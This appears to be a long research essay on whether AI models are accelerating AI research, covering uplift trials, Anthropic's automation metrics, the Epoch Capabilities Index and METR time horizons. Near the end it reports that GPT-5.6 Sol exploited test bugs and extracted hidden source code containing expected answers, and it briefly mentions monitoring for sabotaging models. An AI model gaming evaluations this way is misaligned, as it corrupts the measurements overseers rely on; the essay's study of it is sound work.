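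The trial tested AI tools from early 2025, so the slowdown it found is a dated result. The developers' mistake about their own speed is still relevant, because much of the later evidence on uplift is people's estimates of their own productivity.

METR's attempts to repeat the trial ran into a selection problem. The experiment needs developers who will do some of their work without AI, and fewer are willing to as the tools improve. Some decline to take part, and others hold back the tasks for which they most want AI. For example, suppose AI halves the time for half of all tasks and doesn't affect the rest, saving 25% overall. If developers hold back four fifths of the tasks it helps with, the trial will measure a saving of only 8%. A small measured effect could therefore mean that AI helps little or that it helps so much that developers avoid working without it.

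METR now considers it very difficult to measure uplift accurately in this way. Participants estimate about a twofold gain, but METR advises great caution about these estimates. Paying developers more to work without AI, or assigning tasks instead of letting developers choose them, would reduce the bias. Even with less bias, the measured gain in coding speed would overstate the gain in research speed if people still had to wait for experiments.

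### Random compute budgets

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly assigned compute budgets and comparing how much software progress they make. This would directly test whether labour can replace experiment compute. Whitfill and Wu's regressions produced opposite results on this question.

The size of the cut matters a great deal. If compute's share of research spending is 0.67, as in the OpenAI calculation, and output is proportional to research effort, the same team would produce the following shares of its normal output.

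| Compute budget | No substitution | Complements (σ = 0.5) | Good substitutes (σ = 2.58) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the normal budget | 50% | 60% | 65% |
| One hundredth | 1% | 1.5% | 20% |

Research output varies so much from team to team that halving the compute budget would barely distinguish the two columns on the right, but a hundredfold cut would separate them easily. A hundredfold cut would also create the same ratio of labour to compute as a hundredfold increase in AI researchers with the same number of chips, which is the situation that matters for takeoff.

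If nothing can replace compute, AI labour brings almost no acceleration on fixed hardware, and progress stays close to steady growth. The middle result would favour temporary acceleration. The last result would make self-sustaining acceleration possible, but only if r is also above one. The experiment provides little evidence about a sudden jump unless AI agents take part, because a jump depends on a change in what AI can do.

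But a team with a hundredth of the compute can run only small experiments, so the researchers would also have to test its discoveries in larger runs. Otherwise a team could score well with improvements that are useless to a company.

### Separating data from algorithms

Historical measures of algorithmic efficiency usually include gains from better training data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) compares Llama 2, trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, with the later Qwen3, trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Qwen3 does much better on benchmarks, partly because its developers chose data that resemble them.

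Ho and Whitfill wanted experiments to separate the two sources, and Patel and Han (2026) have since run one in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a published training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. In the largest runs, of 10^19 operations, newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7.

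Multiplying the two gains, 12 and 3.7, gives 44, but changing both together improved efficiency by only 57% a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. The gains overlap when we measure them in compute, as the components did in Gundlach's experiments, so it would be wrong to treat them as separate contributions to a total. The result also depends on the test. Gundlach's team measured prediction error on one fixed collection of text, which reflects less of the benefit of better data than a benchmark does.

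Patel and Han expect the advantage of data to be smaller in large models, which have enough capacity to learn from poor text as well as good. They also say the main value of new recipes may have been to make very large training runs possible, and a small experiment cannot measure that.

The result's implications for takeoff depend on where better data come from. Most of the data collections tested come from the same web archive. If progress means filtering a fixed archive more carefully, the gains must run out, and we should expect a temporary acceleration at most. If AI can keep producing useful new data on fixed hardware, the gains could help sustain an acceleration. If better data mainly require more human experts and larger budgets, progress will follow spending, as the steady-growth hypothesis predicts. The experiment tested no synthetic data, so it does not distinguish these cases.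 It does weaken the assumption that past efficiency gains came mostly from the kind of algorithmic ideas the takeoff models describe.

### From small runs to frontier training

Ho and Whitfill also want to know how well discoveries from small training runs carry over to large ones. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson considers this a key point of disagreement about a software intelligence explosion. If small runs reliably identify the improvements that matter, a company could keep finding them without adding chips, which self-sustaining acceleration requires. If the best improvements show up only in ever larger runs, progress will depend on how fast hardware grows. A method that has almost no effect below some scale and a large effect above it could cause a sudden jump.

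Small experiments can find improvements that work in large models, but they can also understate an improvement's value. Contestants in the speedrun invented an optimiser called Muon that cut training time by 21%, and Cunningham and Shetty note that developers have since used it in models with up to a trillion parameters. The Transformer's advantage would have looked modest in a very small test. In Gundlach's experiments, however, that advantage grew smoothly with scale, so someone could have seen the trend from several small runs at different scales. The experiments showed no threshold of the kind needed for a sudden jump.

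The small experiments used at most about 10^19 operations, far fewer than the 10^26 or so that Forethought estimates for the largest training runs. Some results may reverse at larger scales. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training data helped at small scale but became harmful with enough compute. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which has produced many of the recent gains, may hardly work in small models, because a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reward its successes.

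Only a few companies have enough compute to test an improvement at the scale of a frontier run. They could make the experiment much cheaper by using runs they already plan. Before each run, they would use the small experiments to predict how much each new method should help and record the predictions. Afterwards, they would publish how accurate the predictions were.

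## Measurements of AI's contribution inside AI companies

When a company's models improve, how much more research it gets done depends on which work its researchers hand over, how many agents they run and what then becomes the bottleneck. A test on one small program cannot measure this. The effect, called the response of research effort to AI capability, is one of three factors in the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it the hardest to measure. Outsiders can try a model once it is on sale, but only the company knows how much its researchers produced before and after they got the model, how much computing power their agents used, and what its unreleased models can do.

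### Lines of code, hours saved and research output

Lines of code are easy to count, but an engineer can merge twice as many without doing anything more useful. Hours saved are a closer measure of what matters. They are estimated by asking how long the same work would have taken without AI, which is misleading if AI also changes which work people do. In April 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of software errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives this as an example of work that nobody would otherwise have done, so the fixes did not save the company four years of an engineer's time.

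METR (2026) therefore asked technical workers separately how much AI increased their speed and how much it increased the value of their work to them, their team or their managers. Suppose a researcher uses AI to do in a 40-hour week what would have taken her 120 hours without it. Her speed has tripled. But if half of this work is dashboards and tidying that she would otherwise have skipped, and it is worth a quarter as much per unaided hour as her main work, the value of her week is only about 1.9 times what it would have been without AI.

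Even the value of each person's work overstates the gain in research output if experiments still have to wait for the same chips.

### The reported figures

Anthropic published most of its figures in June 2026 and added an index in September. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index. OpenAI's figure comes from its July announcement of GPT-5.6, which Cunningham and colleagues quote.

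| Series | Earlier value | Latest value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, code by Claude | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 | Share of lines merged into production code |
| Anthropic, code per engineer | 1 (2024) | 8, second quarter of 2026 | Lines merged per day, relative to 2024 |
| Anthropic R&D Automation Index | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" |
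| Anthropic staff poll | None given | About 4 times, March 2026 | Output with AI relative to output without it |
| METR survey | 1.3 times, March 2025 (from memory) | 2 times, March 2026 | Value of work with AI relative to value without it |
| OpenAI, coding inference | 1 | 100, six months later | Share of research compute that runs coding models, relative to the start |

The 80% figure is a conservative count, because Anthropic's records miss some of Claude's work and the remainder includes code that other programs generated. But it is a poor measure of productivity. Since each engineer now merges eight times as much code, the part Claude did not write could be up to 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024. The figures are compatible with people writing as much as before and Claude adding the rest. Anthropic calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity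 gain, and reports that human code review has become a bottleneck.

The R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint, Anthropic rated the work from Slack messages and other internal records, and found more than 90% of it at AL3 or above and none at AL5. The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If a task moves from AL3 to AL4, a researcher may spend one hour on it instead of two, but an experiment that runs for three days still takes three days.

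The staff poll comes closer to measuring the quantity in the equations. Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, its best model at the time, than they would without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most of the extra low-value work. Anthropic still expects the true gain to be somewhat lower than reported, because many people may not have thought carefully about the question. METR also said that calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a critique of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report.

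METR's own survey covered 349 people between February and April 2026. The median answers to its three questions about value were between 1.4x and 2x, while the median for speed was 3x. These answers may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and METR's staff, who know its research on how people overestimate AI's help, gave lower answers than any other group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR was able to check public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

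The gap between the fourfold gain at Anthropic and the twofold gain in METR's survey may be partly real, since Anthropic's researchers had a newer model and many of METR's respondents were academics and students. METR's respondents also expected their gain to rise from 2 to 2.5 times by March 2027, a smaller proportional increase than they remembered from the previous year. Slowing growth of this kind would be expected if the acceleration were temporary, but the forecast is a guess by people who may also have misjudged their current gain.

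Anthropic has also measured something close to research taste, which the AI Futures Model extrapolates from other fields. It collected 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred the best model's idea 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But in another 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' ideas only about 20% of the time. The test shows that Claude's judgement is improving, but not that it is better than a researcher's.

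In another of Anthropic's tests, Claude tries to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how much room for improvement the starting program leaves. In the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, a later Claude model sped up a program that people had already optimised heavily by only about 1.5%.

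### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold figure to check roughly whether the feedback loop already sustains itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. Across past models, the score rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of 2.7. If a gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as an equal gain in compute, tripling efficiency adds about 7 points.

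They set r to one because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. After efficiency triples, ideas are then so much harder to find that the next tripling takes three times the research effort to arrive as quickly. The 7 extra points supply that effort if each point adds about 15%. In the loop condition, this is 1/(1 × 6.5), or 0.154. (The percentages in this calculation are differences in natural logarithms.)

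Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any uplift. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If uplift rose from nothing to fourfold over those 16 points, each point added log(4)/16, or about 9%. This is well below the 15% threshold, which would have required uplift to rise about twelvefold. The economists conclude that the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining, but they think research effort is becoming more responsive to capability.

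The next table shows r for different values of the two growth rates used to calculate it. These results come from applying the paper's formula and are not further estimates from the paper.

| Yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth of research effort | r | Extra effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 7% |
| 3-fold | 3.7-fold | 0.85 | 18% |
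| 10-fold | 3.7-fold | 1.8 | 9% |

If growth is tenfold, which Ho considers most likely, and effort still triples, the threshold falls to 7% per point, and the rate implied by Anthropic's fourfold figure is above it. METR's range of 1.4 to 2 times implies 2 to 4% per point over the same 16 points, which is below the threshold in every row.

Faster growth in research effort raises the threshold. If effort grew faster than the economists assumed and produced the same gains, each unit of effort achieved less. OpenAI's hundredfold rise in coding inference suggests that effort may have grown faster. Suppose that coding inference went from 0.1% to 10% of its research spending in those six months. If an input's share of spending equals its elasticity, the rise added only about 10% to research effort, because coding inference was a tiny share of spending for most of the period. If this continued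 for a year, effort would grow about 3.7-fold instead of threefold, as in the last two rows. Cunningham and colleagues left out this adjustment, partly because their estimate of efficiency growth dates from 2024. That seems right, since dividing old gains by new effort would make r look too low.

The 7% threshold also fits badly with the rest of the calculation. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, better algorithms alone would add 15 ECI points a year. Opus 4.8 scored only 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though it came out more than a year later, so larger training runs would have contributed almost nothing. Perhaps efficiency grew more slowly, or capability responds less strongly to it. With a response of 4 instead of 6.5, the threshold would be 12%, and the fourfold figure would again fail to meet it.

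A larger problem is that uplift applies to labour, which is only one input to research. If labour has an exponent of 0.33, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation from OpenAI's budget, a fourfold rise in labour output increases research effort only 1.6-fold. That is about 3% per ECI point, too little to pass in any row.

But the calculation could also be too pessimistic, because 9% is an average over 16 points and the condition depends on the most recent ones. For example, a single poll cannot rule out that uplift was 1.5 after the first ten points and 4 after the last six. In that case, the last six points would have added about 16% each, which passes even the original threshold.

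Company accounts offer a check that does not rely on anyone's memory. Each extra ECI point raises research effort by AI systems' share of research spending times γ, the relative value of extra capability. If γ is between 0.15 and 0.3, AI systems would need at least half of the research budget for each point to add 15%. At a share of 10%, each point would add 1.5 to 3%, close to the result from METR's survey. This check is also rough, because the estimates of γ are old. OpenAI's figure of a hundredfold rise over six months shows only that the share was at most 1% at the start, not what it is now.

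### More automation at the same pace

The technology writer Ramez Naam has argued that automation has increased but progress has not sped up. If Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading a quarter of it, and AI kept improving at the same pace, this kind of automation may contribute little to progress.

Some of Anthropic's examples fit his argument. The company reports that its models could complete four-minute tasks in March 2024, tasks of an hour and a half a year later, and twelve-hour tasks a year after that. Task length grew 22-fold in the first year but only eightfold in the second, when Claude took over most of the coding. However, three models are too few to establish a slowdown, and Anthropic says the longer trend has accelerated, with task length doubling every four months instead of every seven.

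The best reply to Naam is that the effect would be too small and too recent to see. Developing a model takes months, so the models available in August came largely from work that Claude did not lead. Suppose AI added 25% to research effort in those six months, on top of the usual growth in effort. With λ = 0.75, algorithmic progress would be 18% faster. If algorithms account for half of all AI progress, overall progress would be only about 9% faster, which is too small a difference to detect in a few months of benchmark scores.

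I find this reply convincing for now, but it also makes the index weak evidence for a strong acceleration. If Claude leads half of the research for two years and the pace still has not changed, steady growth would be the better explanation.

Anthropic has also used a sustained doubling of the pace of progress as a test. If λ is 0.75, briefly doubling the pace of algorithmic progress requires about 2.5 times the research effort. Keeping the pace doubled also requires effort to grow twice as fast, ninefold a year instead of threefold. The test is therefore fairly good at excluding short accelerations, such as one burst of easy improvements from a new agent.

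But the test detects self-sustaining acceleration late. Suppose that the total elasticity is 1.2, so that acceleration sustains itself from the start, and that the first doubling of efficiency takes eight months. The pace then doubles only after five doublings of efficiency, or about two and a half years. A company could also pass the test without any self-sustaining acceleration if it bought enough chips. METR made a related criticism in its review of Anthropic's February report, saying that the report didn't account for the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI fully automates the research.

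### Data that would separate the hypotheses

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for companies to track. Several measure oversight, such as how often a company's monitoring would catch a model instructed to sabotage experiments, or how many defects remain in AI-generated work after review. These matter for safety but do little to tell the four hypotheses apart. Most of the others overlap with the data that Cunningham and colleagues request.

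| Data | Who asks for it | How it bears on the hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score, each year and at several training scales | Both | A constant rate of improvement favours steady growth. Self-sustaining acceleration needs gains that continue without larger runs. |
| Share of research resources used to run AI researchers | Both | A small share favours steady growth. Self-sustaining acceleration is more likely if the share is large. |
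| Share used for experiments | Both | A steep rise as AI labour becomes plentiful favours temporary acceleration. |
| How researchers spend their time, and what AI may do without approval | Chan and colleagues | If human work stops shrinking, this favours temporary acceleration. If it keeps shrinking, acceleration may sustain itself. |
| Results from AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | Both | If AI's gains run out quickly, this favours temporary acceleration. |
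| Number and seniority of researchers | Both | Separates acceleration that AI sustains from growth that comes from hiring. |
| Research productivity with a more capable model | Cunningham and colleagues | Gives the response to compare with the 15% threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. |
| Scores of each new model on research tasks | Chan and colleagues | An abrupt break from the earlier trend favours a sudden jump. |
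| Spending on data, revenue and the cost of raising money | Cunningham and colleagues | Shows how far progress depends on growing outside inputs, as in steady growth. |

Chan and colleagues stress that these metrics work best in combination. For example, the capital share (spending on compute as a percentage of all AI research spending) could rise because AI is replacing researchers or because the company is buying more chips for experiments. A breakdown of how the company uses its compute would show which. Headcount is also ambiguous. Chan and colleagues treat a fall as a sign of automation, but a company may hire more people because AI makes each of them more productive.

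The most direct request is for a randomised trial of how much extra capability raises productivity. A company could give some researchers its new model and let others keep the previous one. Since everyone would still have AI, fewer people should refuse to take part than in METR's trials. However, if the natural logarithm of researchers' productivity has a standard deviation of 0.5, a company would need about 175 researchers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15% difference. If each ECI point added 15%, comparing models five points apart would reduce this to about seven per group, but the result would be an average over all five points.

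Some of the other data would be much easier for companies to collect. Chan and colleagues consider headcount, the distribution of compute and the capital share relatively straightforward. They suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, since such figures can be commercially sensitive, and possibly publish only industry-wide totals. Totals would protect the companies but could hide an acceleration at a single one.

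### Self-reporting and incentives

Evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. A company that tracks twenty measures can publish only the three that rose most. Readers would then see large increases whether or not research was speeding up, so the published figures are weaker evidence of a speedup than they seem, with a likelihood ratio closer to one.

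Companies may also want the numbers to look high. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic published its June figures while it was preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion and urging an industry-wide pause. High automation figures could help it impress investors and support its warning. This does not make the figures false, and Anthropic also published results that weaken its case, including its models' poor record against researchers who had chosen well.

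AI companies currently have little reason to avoid reporting high figures for AI's contribution to their work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) lists the metrics that Anthropic and OpenAI have reported. OpenAI's include the speed of experiments and how often agents need human help. Neither company has proposed a level at which these metrics would trigger limits on its work. If companies or governments set such levels, companies would have a reason to report lower figures, and figures from before and after the change might not be comparable.

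Some measurements also rely on the models themselves. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, 50 percentage points higher than six months earlier, but another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded. A consistent bias in those judgments would have little effect on the trend, but a change in the judge or in the mix of tasks could have a large one. Anthropic acknowledges that changing workloads can move the rate in the short term.

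Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Anthropic plans to keep publishing its September measurements and to bring in independent evaluators to monitor key metrics. Independent evaluators could also ask staff at every leading company METR's questions about value, using the same wording each time, and repeat them with each new model. METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers too, because they may judge the value of someone's work more accurately than that person does.

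## Public trends in AI capability

Company records show how much work AI does on its successors. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, measure how good those successors are. Outsiders can run most benchmarks on any released model. If feedback is speeding up AI research, benchmark scores should eventually rise faster.

Suppose the best score has been rising by 10 points a year, on a scale where equal steps represent equal proportional gains in effective compute. Under steady growth, it keeps rising at about that rate. Under temporary acceleration, the rate might step up to 20, stay there for a while and then fall back. Under self-sustaining acceleration, the rate keeps climbing, for example from 10 to 13, 17 and 22. Under a sudden jump, the score rises by 10 points a year, with no sign of a coming change, until one new model raises it by 50 at once.

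Any early bend would be slight, because it is proportional to s(r − 1) and AI did little of the research until recently.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Most benchmarks are informative for only a year or two, because weak models score near zero and strong ones soon score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore put many benchmarks on one scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Their equation is

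score = σ(α · (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%.

The fitting procedure adjusts every C, D and α together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the recorded ones. The first version used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. An early model and a recent one can be compared even if they share no benchmark, because a chain of other models and benchmarks links them. The fit uses no release dates or compute figures, so it assumes no trend over time.

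Epoch AI sets its capability index's zero point and unit size arbitrarily, by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Because each model gets a single score, the index also doesn't show how models differ on particular skills. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering by 167 to 164.

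### The break in 2024 and the rate since

To see whether progress had changed pace, Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one break to the best scores and estimated from the data that the break came in April 2024. The best score rose by 0.352 of their units per year before the break and by 0.689 per year after it. The later rate is 1.95 times the earlier one, just short of the factor of two they had chosen as their threshold for an acceleration.

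Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a definite date, to the data up to some point and checks how well each predicts the next six months. For the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics, the best predictor was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, and one for all others. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. However, several curves that bend upwards predicted nearly as well, so the data do not determine the shape of the trend.

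Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the best ECI score has risen in a nearly straight line. Epoch AI puts the rate at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 137 that September, GPT-5 scored 150 eleven months later, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 thirteen months after that, a gain of about 15 points a year over both intervals. The rate of improvement therefore appears to have risen once and then stayed constant for two years, even though AI was taking over much of the coding at the leading companies.

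Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, lists a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Growth of 15 points a year from GPT-5 would have put the best score at about 169. The 90% intervals for recent leading models extend about three points either way, so 174 is probably above the earlier trend. But it is only one reading, and Epoch AI re-estimates the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks. GPT-4, for example, scores 126 in one edition and 122 in another. Subtracting Astra's 166 from 174 could therefore exaggerate the latest gain.

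### How soon the index would show an acceleration

Ho and colleagues tested their method on artificial data in which they knew when progress sped up. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months if progress sped up across all models. Noise affected detection time the most, and an eightfold increase in noise made detection about four times slower on average.

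The method also raised many false alarms. When the artificial data contained no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Even if it caught every real doubling, an alarm would therefore have a likelihood ratio of only about 2.6, which would raise a 50% probability to 72%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to decide when to investigate further.

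A public index also leaves out models that companies have not released. Between August and October 2026, METR examined scores for such models at Anthropic, along with other internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the rate rose from about 15 points a year to about 29. That version relies mostly on internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

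This result depends heavily on the unreleased models. The blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with progress at the old pace before and after it. Including the unreleased models makes a steeper trend line more plausible. But when METR added other companies' models, the acceleration fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times. The lower figure may be more accurate if Anthropic was behind in 2025 and has been catching up, but it may be too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks.

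Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further reservations from METR. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. I think the finding is fairly good evidence that something sped up at Anthropic, but much weaker evidence that the pace will keep rising.

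### METR's time horizons

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI agents. For each model, they fitted a curve relating the chance of success to the time people took, then found the task length at which the chance is 50%. This time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and they thought growth might have sped up in 2024.

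Estimates of the recent growth rate depend on the start date. In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which uses more tasks than the previous version, and estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. Globaia gives 129 days for the period from 2023 to April 2026. Few models set a new record in such a short period, so each one strongly affects the slope.

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a statistical fit from taking extreme values. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. With a doubling time of four months, a 20% reduction equals less than six weeks of progress, so the correction hardly affects the trend.

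A shortage of long tasks is a much larger problem. METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes to locate the 50% point. METR (2026) noted in a progress report that the tasks behind the original measurements mostly took people eight hours or less. Only five of the 228 tasks in the current suite take 16 hours or more.

METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at four months per doubling. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concludes that the apparent acceleration in this period could be real or a statistical artefact.

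METR now warns on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable. In August 2026, the newest entry was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May with an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours.

Cheating has made the measurements less reliable. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon ranges from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treats these attempts (The Decoder, *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*), and METR considers none of the values reliable.

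In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks aimed at AI research, including a restricted version of the NanoGPT speedrun. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The time horizon therefore supports a faster trend after 2024, but it can't currently show whether that trend changed again in 2026.

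### How the scale can create an acceleration

A change of scale can turn a straight line into a curve, as with the chess programs' Elo ratings. The table below shows four models, released a year apart, on three scales. The second and third scales are formulas applied to the first score, x.

| Scale | Scores of the four models | Gain each year |
|---|---|---|
| Original score, x | 100, 110, 120, 130 | 10, 10, 10 |
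| x² / 100 | 100, 121, 144, 169 | 21, 23, 25 |
| 200 − 10,000/x | 100, 109, 117, 123 | 9, 8, 6 |

All three scales rank the models in the same order. Progress is steady on the original scale, speeds up on the squared one and slows down on the third. If the ranking is all we know, we can't say which description is right.

Uneven stretching of the ECI scale could cause this problem. Choosing other values for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would stretch the whole scale evenly, so a straight line would stay straight. The ECI avoids uneven stretching by assuming that every benchmark follows an S-curve of the same basic form. This works best where many models have been tested on both easy and hard benchmarks. If few have, the data provide little evidence of whether a point at the top of the scale represents the same improvement as one at the bottom.

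Some scales are meaningful in themselves, such as hours of human work, dollars, the odds of success on a fixed task, or training compute. Even with these, we have to choose between using the quantity and using its logarithm. For example, a time horizon that doubles every four months curves steeply upward when plotted in hours but forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

Effective compute is the natural scale for takeoff models because their equations describe algorithmic efficiency. If a 2.7-fold increase in training compute still adds 6.5 ECI points, as it did for past models, a gain of 14 points a year is equivalent to an 8.6-fold yearly increase in effective compute. But if the same increase now adds only 5 points, 14 points a year is equivalent to a 16-fold increase, and growth in effective compute has accelerated substantially even though the ECI trend is a straight line. Testing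 several sizes of a new model trained by the same method would show which conversion is right.

Time horizons depend on a similar assumption, that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need to complete it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's data and finds that human time predicts difficulty well overall, but the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. A model series that improves steadily could therefore seem to change pace as its horizon passes through that range.

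### Whether time horizons must outgrow an exponential

Kwa and colleagues, like Lifland, argue that the time horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially if AI is to match people at tasks of every length.

The argument is valid, but little about takeoff speed follows from it. Suppose algorithmic efficiency grows at a constant rate and AI overtakes people at tasks of every length once it reaches a certain level of capability. The horizon then goes to infinity as AI approaches that level, without any speedup in AI research. Horizon growth of this kind is compatible with all four hypotheses.

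The argument also doesn't show that the curve has already begun to bend. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task. An agent with a two-hour horizon would then succeed at half of two-hour tasks, a quarter of four-hour tasks and an eighth of six-hour tasks. Halving the failure rate doubles the horizon. If the failure rate keeps falling by the same proportion each year, the horizon grows exponentially but stays finite. It becomes infinite only if agents stop failing or can always recover from their mistakes.

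This model is only approximate. It implies that the 80% horizon is 32% of the 50% horizon, so GPT-5, with a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, should have an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. METR measured 25 minutes, so GPT-5 was less reliable on short tasks than a constant failure rate would imply.

A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (2025) saw that 25-minute result as strong evidence against the faster-than-exponential curve in *AI 2027*, which put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. Reaching four hours by then would have taken more than three doublings in under five months. The result counts against that curve, but a faster-than-exponential curve that bends more gently could still be right.

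METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It takes longer to distinguish exponential growth from growth that is slightly faster. Suppose two time horizons start out equal. One doubles every four months, while the other first doubles in four months and then takes 10% less time for each doubling than for the one before. The second horizon is only 1.3 times as long as the first after a year and 6.5 times as long after two years, which is still less than the 13-fold range of METR's interval for Opus 4.6. Testing on longer tasks would do more to distinguish the two trends than better curve-fitting would.

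### Rival causes of a faster trend

The acceleration in 2024 began before studies had clearly shown that AI speeds up AI research, so this feedback is unlikely to have caused it. Epoch AI thinks reasoning models were the cause, though companies also began to use more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer at about the same time.

These methods work best where a computer can check the answer. The three measures that accelerated mainly cover programming and mathematics, skills that companies have deliberately tried to improve. A fourth measure showed no acceleration. It is based on the benchmark WeirdML V2, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. This measure covers only about a year before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration. Still, progress on untested skills may have been slower than the ECI suggests. *How good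 are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Claude Mythos Preview may have used more training compute than Anthropic's earlier trend would predict. That could explain a jump by one model, and later models might then return to a slower pace. Anthropic may also have tuned its models to its internal benchmarks. METR later ruled out faster growth of training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, so tuning is the more serious of the two alternative explanations.

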